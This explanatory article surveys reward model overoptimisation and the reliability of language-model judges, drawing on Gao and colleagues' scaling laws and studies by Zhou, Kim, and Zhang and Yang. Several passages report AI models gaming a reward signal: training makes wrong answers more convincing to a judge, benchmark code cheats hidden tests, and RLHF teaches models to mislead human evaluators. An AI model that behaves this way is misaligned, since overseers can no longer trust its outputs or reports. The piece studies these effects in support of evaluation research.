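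Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

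### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With larger proxies, the constants changed smoothly and the gold score peaked higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and only $\beta$ changed, shrinking as the proxies grew. In the invented example, halving $\beta$ would move the peak from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ and double its height.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

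A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at nearly the same distance from each policy's starting point.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve, and optimisation means picking a high one. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, the data limit how good an answer the policy can knowingly pick. A divergence of $K$ sets a second limit, and the gain is roughly proportional to

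$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

According to the formula, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Its stopping rule is that the divergence should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

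### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest version needs only random error. If a proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, an answer with a very high proxy score probably had lucky noise. When both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

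$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold scores have three times the variance of the noise, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, but only three-quarters as fast.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy learned to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues expected errors of this kind to cause most of the decline. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

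An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but best-of-n selection picks the same answers as it would with the true scores, so the error does no harm.

### What a learned gold standard can show

The gold model cost less to use than human raters and always gave the same answer the same score. Its scores were also correct by definition, because the experiment treated them as the truth. Gao and colleagues could hardly have scored enough answers with human raters to fit these curves.

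The experiment, however, measured the gap between the gold model and smaller proxy models trained on its labels. All of them used the GPT-3 architecture and started from similar pretraining. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident answers, optimisation will produce more of these answers and both scores will rise.

Such shared errors make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Suppose people's true satisfaction follows $d(1-0.35d)$, and a shared error adds $0.1d^2$ to the gold score. The gold score then follows the curve in the table, which peaks at 147 answers. People's satisfaction peaks at 0.71 with about 20 answers and has dropped to 0.60 by 147, so a developer who stopped at the gold peak would have gone too far.

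Gao and colleagues print the selected answers to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. They included the example to show that individual questions don't follow the average curve, but it also shows that the gold model scored a worse answer above the riddle's usual solution. They acknowledge that correlation between reward models might stop the results from transferring to real settings.

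According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than its proxies, to simulate human preferences being too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The size difference doesn't make the gold model independent of its proxies. Aouad and colleagues improved on this by using a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, though models from different families can still share errors.

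Before the gold model experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had found a similar pattern using human judgements. Optimising against a reward model at first produced summaries that people liked better, then ones they liked less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The rise and fall therefore isn't caused by using a learned model as the reference, although this one result can't confirm the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train a policy without a separate reward model. However, it used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference, so it is no more independent of language models than the gold model experiment.

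### Training against a judge, with an answer key

Verified answers provide a stricter test. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write several answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions and judge them itself, without an answer key. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, Zhou checked it on 1,319 new questions for which a key was available:

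| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The judge overestimated accuracy by 51 points before training, and training on its rewards added another 23. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the overestimate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's rewards caused the 23-point increase.

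After training, the wrong answers were more convincing. On a smaller set of questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of them, up from 65% before training. Error rates measured before training therefore can't be used to correct the judge's scores afterwards. The original judge had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 35%. Using these rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true accuracy of 21% before training, but it turns the 93.8% pass rate after training into an estimated accuracy of about 92%.

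Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. A judge can't overestimate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a weak policy leaves more room for overestimation. When the models could reason first, they answered correctly about 76% to 88% of the time, and the overestimate was only 9 to 13 points. The effect also varied between runs. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the judge inflated the pass rate in three of five runs.

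Selection without training can have the same effect. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and Zhou picked the ones its own judge preferred. The share of picked programs that passed hidden tests was 27% with one program to choose from and 29% with sixteen, while the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Revising tables and research proposals

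In Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned a picture of a table into code for a web page. It wrote a first version, then went through seven rounds of scoring the code, listing its errors and revising it. Kim scored how closely each version matched the correct table, from 0 to 1.

On 476 financial tables, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from other documents, it stayed level. Some of the revisions were better than the first version, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. Choosing the version the judge scored highest gave slightly worse financial tables than keeping the first version, and achieved at most 28% of the possible improvement on the other tables. The judge often gave versions of different quality the same score.

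On the 99 financial tables where Kim could compare revision with and without the judge's feedback, quality fell just as much without it. The model was making tables less correct by rewriting them, not exploiting the judge's errors, so this is a different failure from overoptimisation. Part of the decline may also reflect the dataset's formatting conventions. In one example, the judge flagged a section label in an ordinary cell and the model stretched the label across the table, which counted as an error because the dataset doesn't format labels that way. No human checked whether the revised tables were harder to use, and the average decline didn't recur in later runs.

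A judge can agree well with the reference overall and still select poorly, because selection requires ranking similar answers to the same prompt. Kim cites a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference, but choosing by those scores achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Having the judge compare answers in pairs raised that share to 61%.

Zhang and Yang looked for overoptimisation in a milder setting and didn't detect it. A model from a third family revised 40 research proposals six times, using a judge's feedback. The judge then scored the final versions afresh and rated them 0.30 standard deviations better than the originals (0.10 to 0.53). For 20 proposals, they also made revisions without the judge's feedback and had a judge from another family compare the results. The versions revised with feedback were ahead by 0.06 standard deviations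 (−0.17 to 0.30).

Zhang and Yang conclude that the test excludes judge-specific gains of 0.26 standard deviations or more, while gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. Even this bound may be too strong, because a gain from exploiting one judge's quirks wouldn't show up in another judge's scores, so overoptimisation would also produce a small difference there. In a separate test, proposals on which the old and new judges differed most did not clearly lose more of their gains under the other judge, but with 40 proposals the test could exclude only correlations of about 0.41 or stronger.

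The four experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | What scored the answers | What checked the scores | Optimisation | Quality by that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model trained for the task | Larger reward model | Choosing from up to 60,000 answers, or reinforcement learning | Rose, then fell |
| Zhou | The policy's own judge | Answer key | Two rounds of training | Flat |
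| Kim | The generator's own judge | Correct tables | Seven revisions | Fell on one dataset, level on the other |
| Zhang and Yang | A separate judge | Judge from another family | Six revisions | No clear benefit from the judge's feedback |

Gao and colleagues' proxies had learned the gold model's preferences on similar prompts, so a little optimisation against them helped. Zhou's judge was poor at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones from the start, and training rewarded whatever it passed. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, a model that never trained on the scores made six mild revisions. That is much less optimisation pressure than in the other two experiments, so their result is compatible with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve.

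### Where the chain of judges can end

A team that doubts its judge can check it with a stronger one, but the stronger judge needs checking too. In Zhou's experiment, a judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of judges from three families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% in its best run. Training against the panel led both the panel and a larger judge outside it to accept wrong answers. A stronger judge may also be related to the system it scores, which causes preference leakage.

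The judge did much better when it had to solve the problem itself. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown. It could solve 93% of these questions, so it usually had a correct answer of its own to grade against.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23 but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested the same idea on ten judges of answers to questions about images, and the method increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%.

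The chain ends only at a reference that doesn't rely on another model's opinion. Verified answers are the strongest option where they exist, but tests can have gaps. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) evaluates code that language models write to make graphics chips run faster. After its developers corrected the speed baseline and added hidden tests, 453 programs still appeared faster than the baseline. Two language models then audited these programs, which helped the developers find and confirm six cases of cheating that the tests had missed.

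Human labels can be used to score tasks that have no answer key. An automated judge can reduce the number of labels needed, but by at most half if it is no more accurate than the system it scores. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Human labels are more reliable when raters have the time and tools to check an answer.

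Observed outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a repaired program kept running, don't depend on how convincing an answer looked. But they arrive late, and factors other than the answer often affect them.

Any of these references can be used on a sample of answers rather than all of them. In Zhou's experiment, checking 200 of the trained model's answers against the key would have put the model's accuracy at about 20%, give or take 6 points, while the judge was passing 94%. The sample has to come from the model after training, because training can change both the model's accuracy and the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts.
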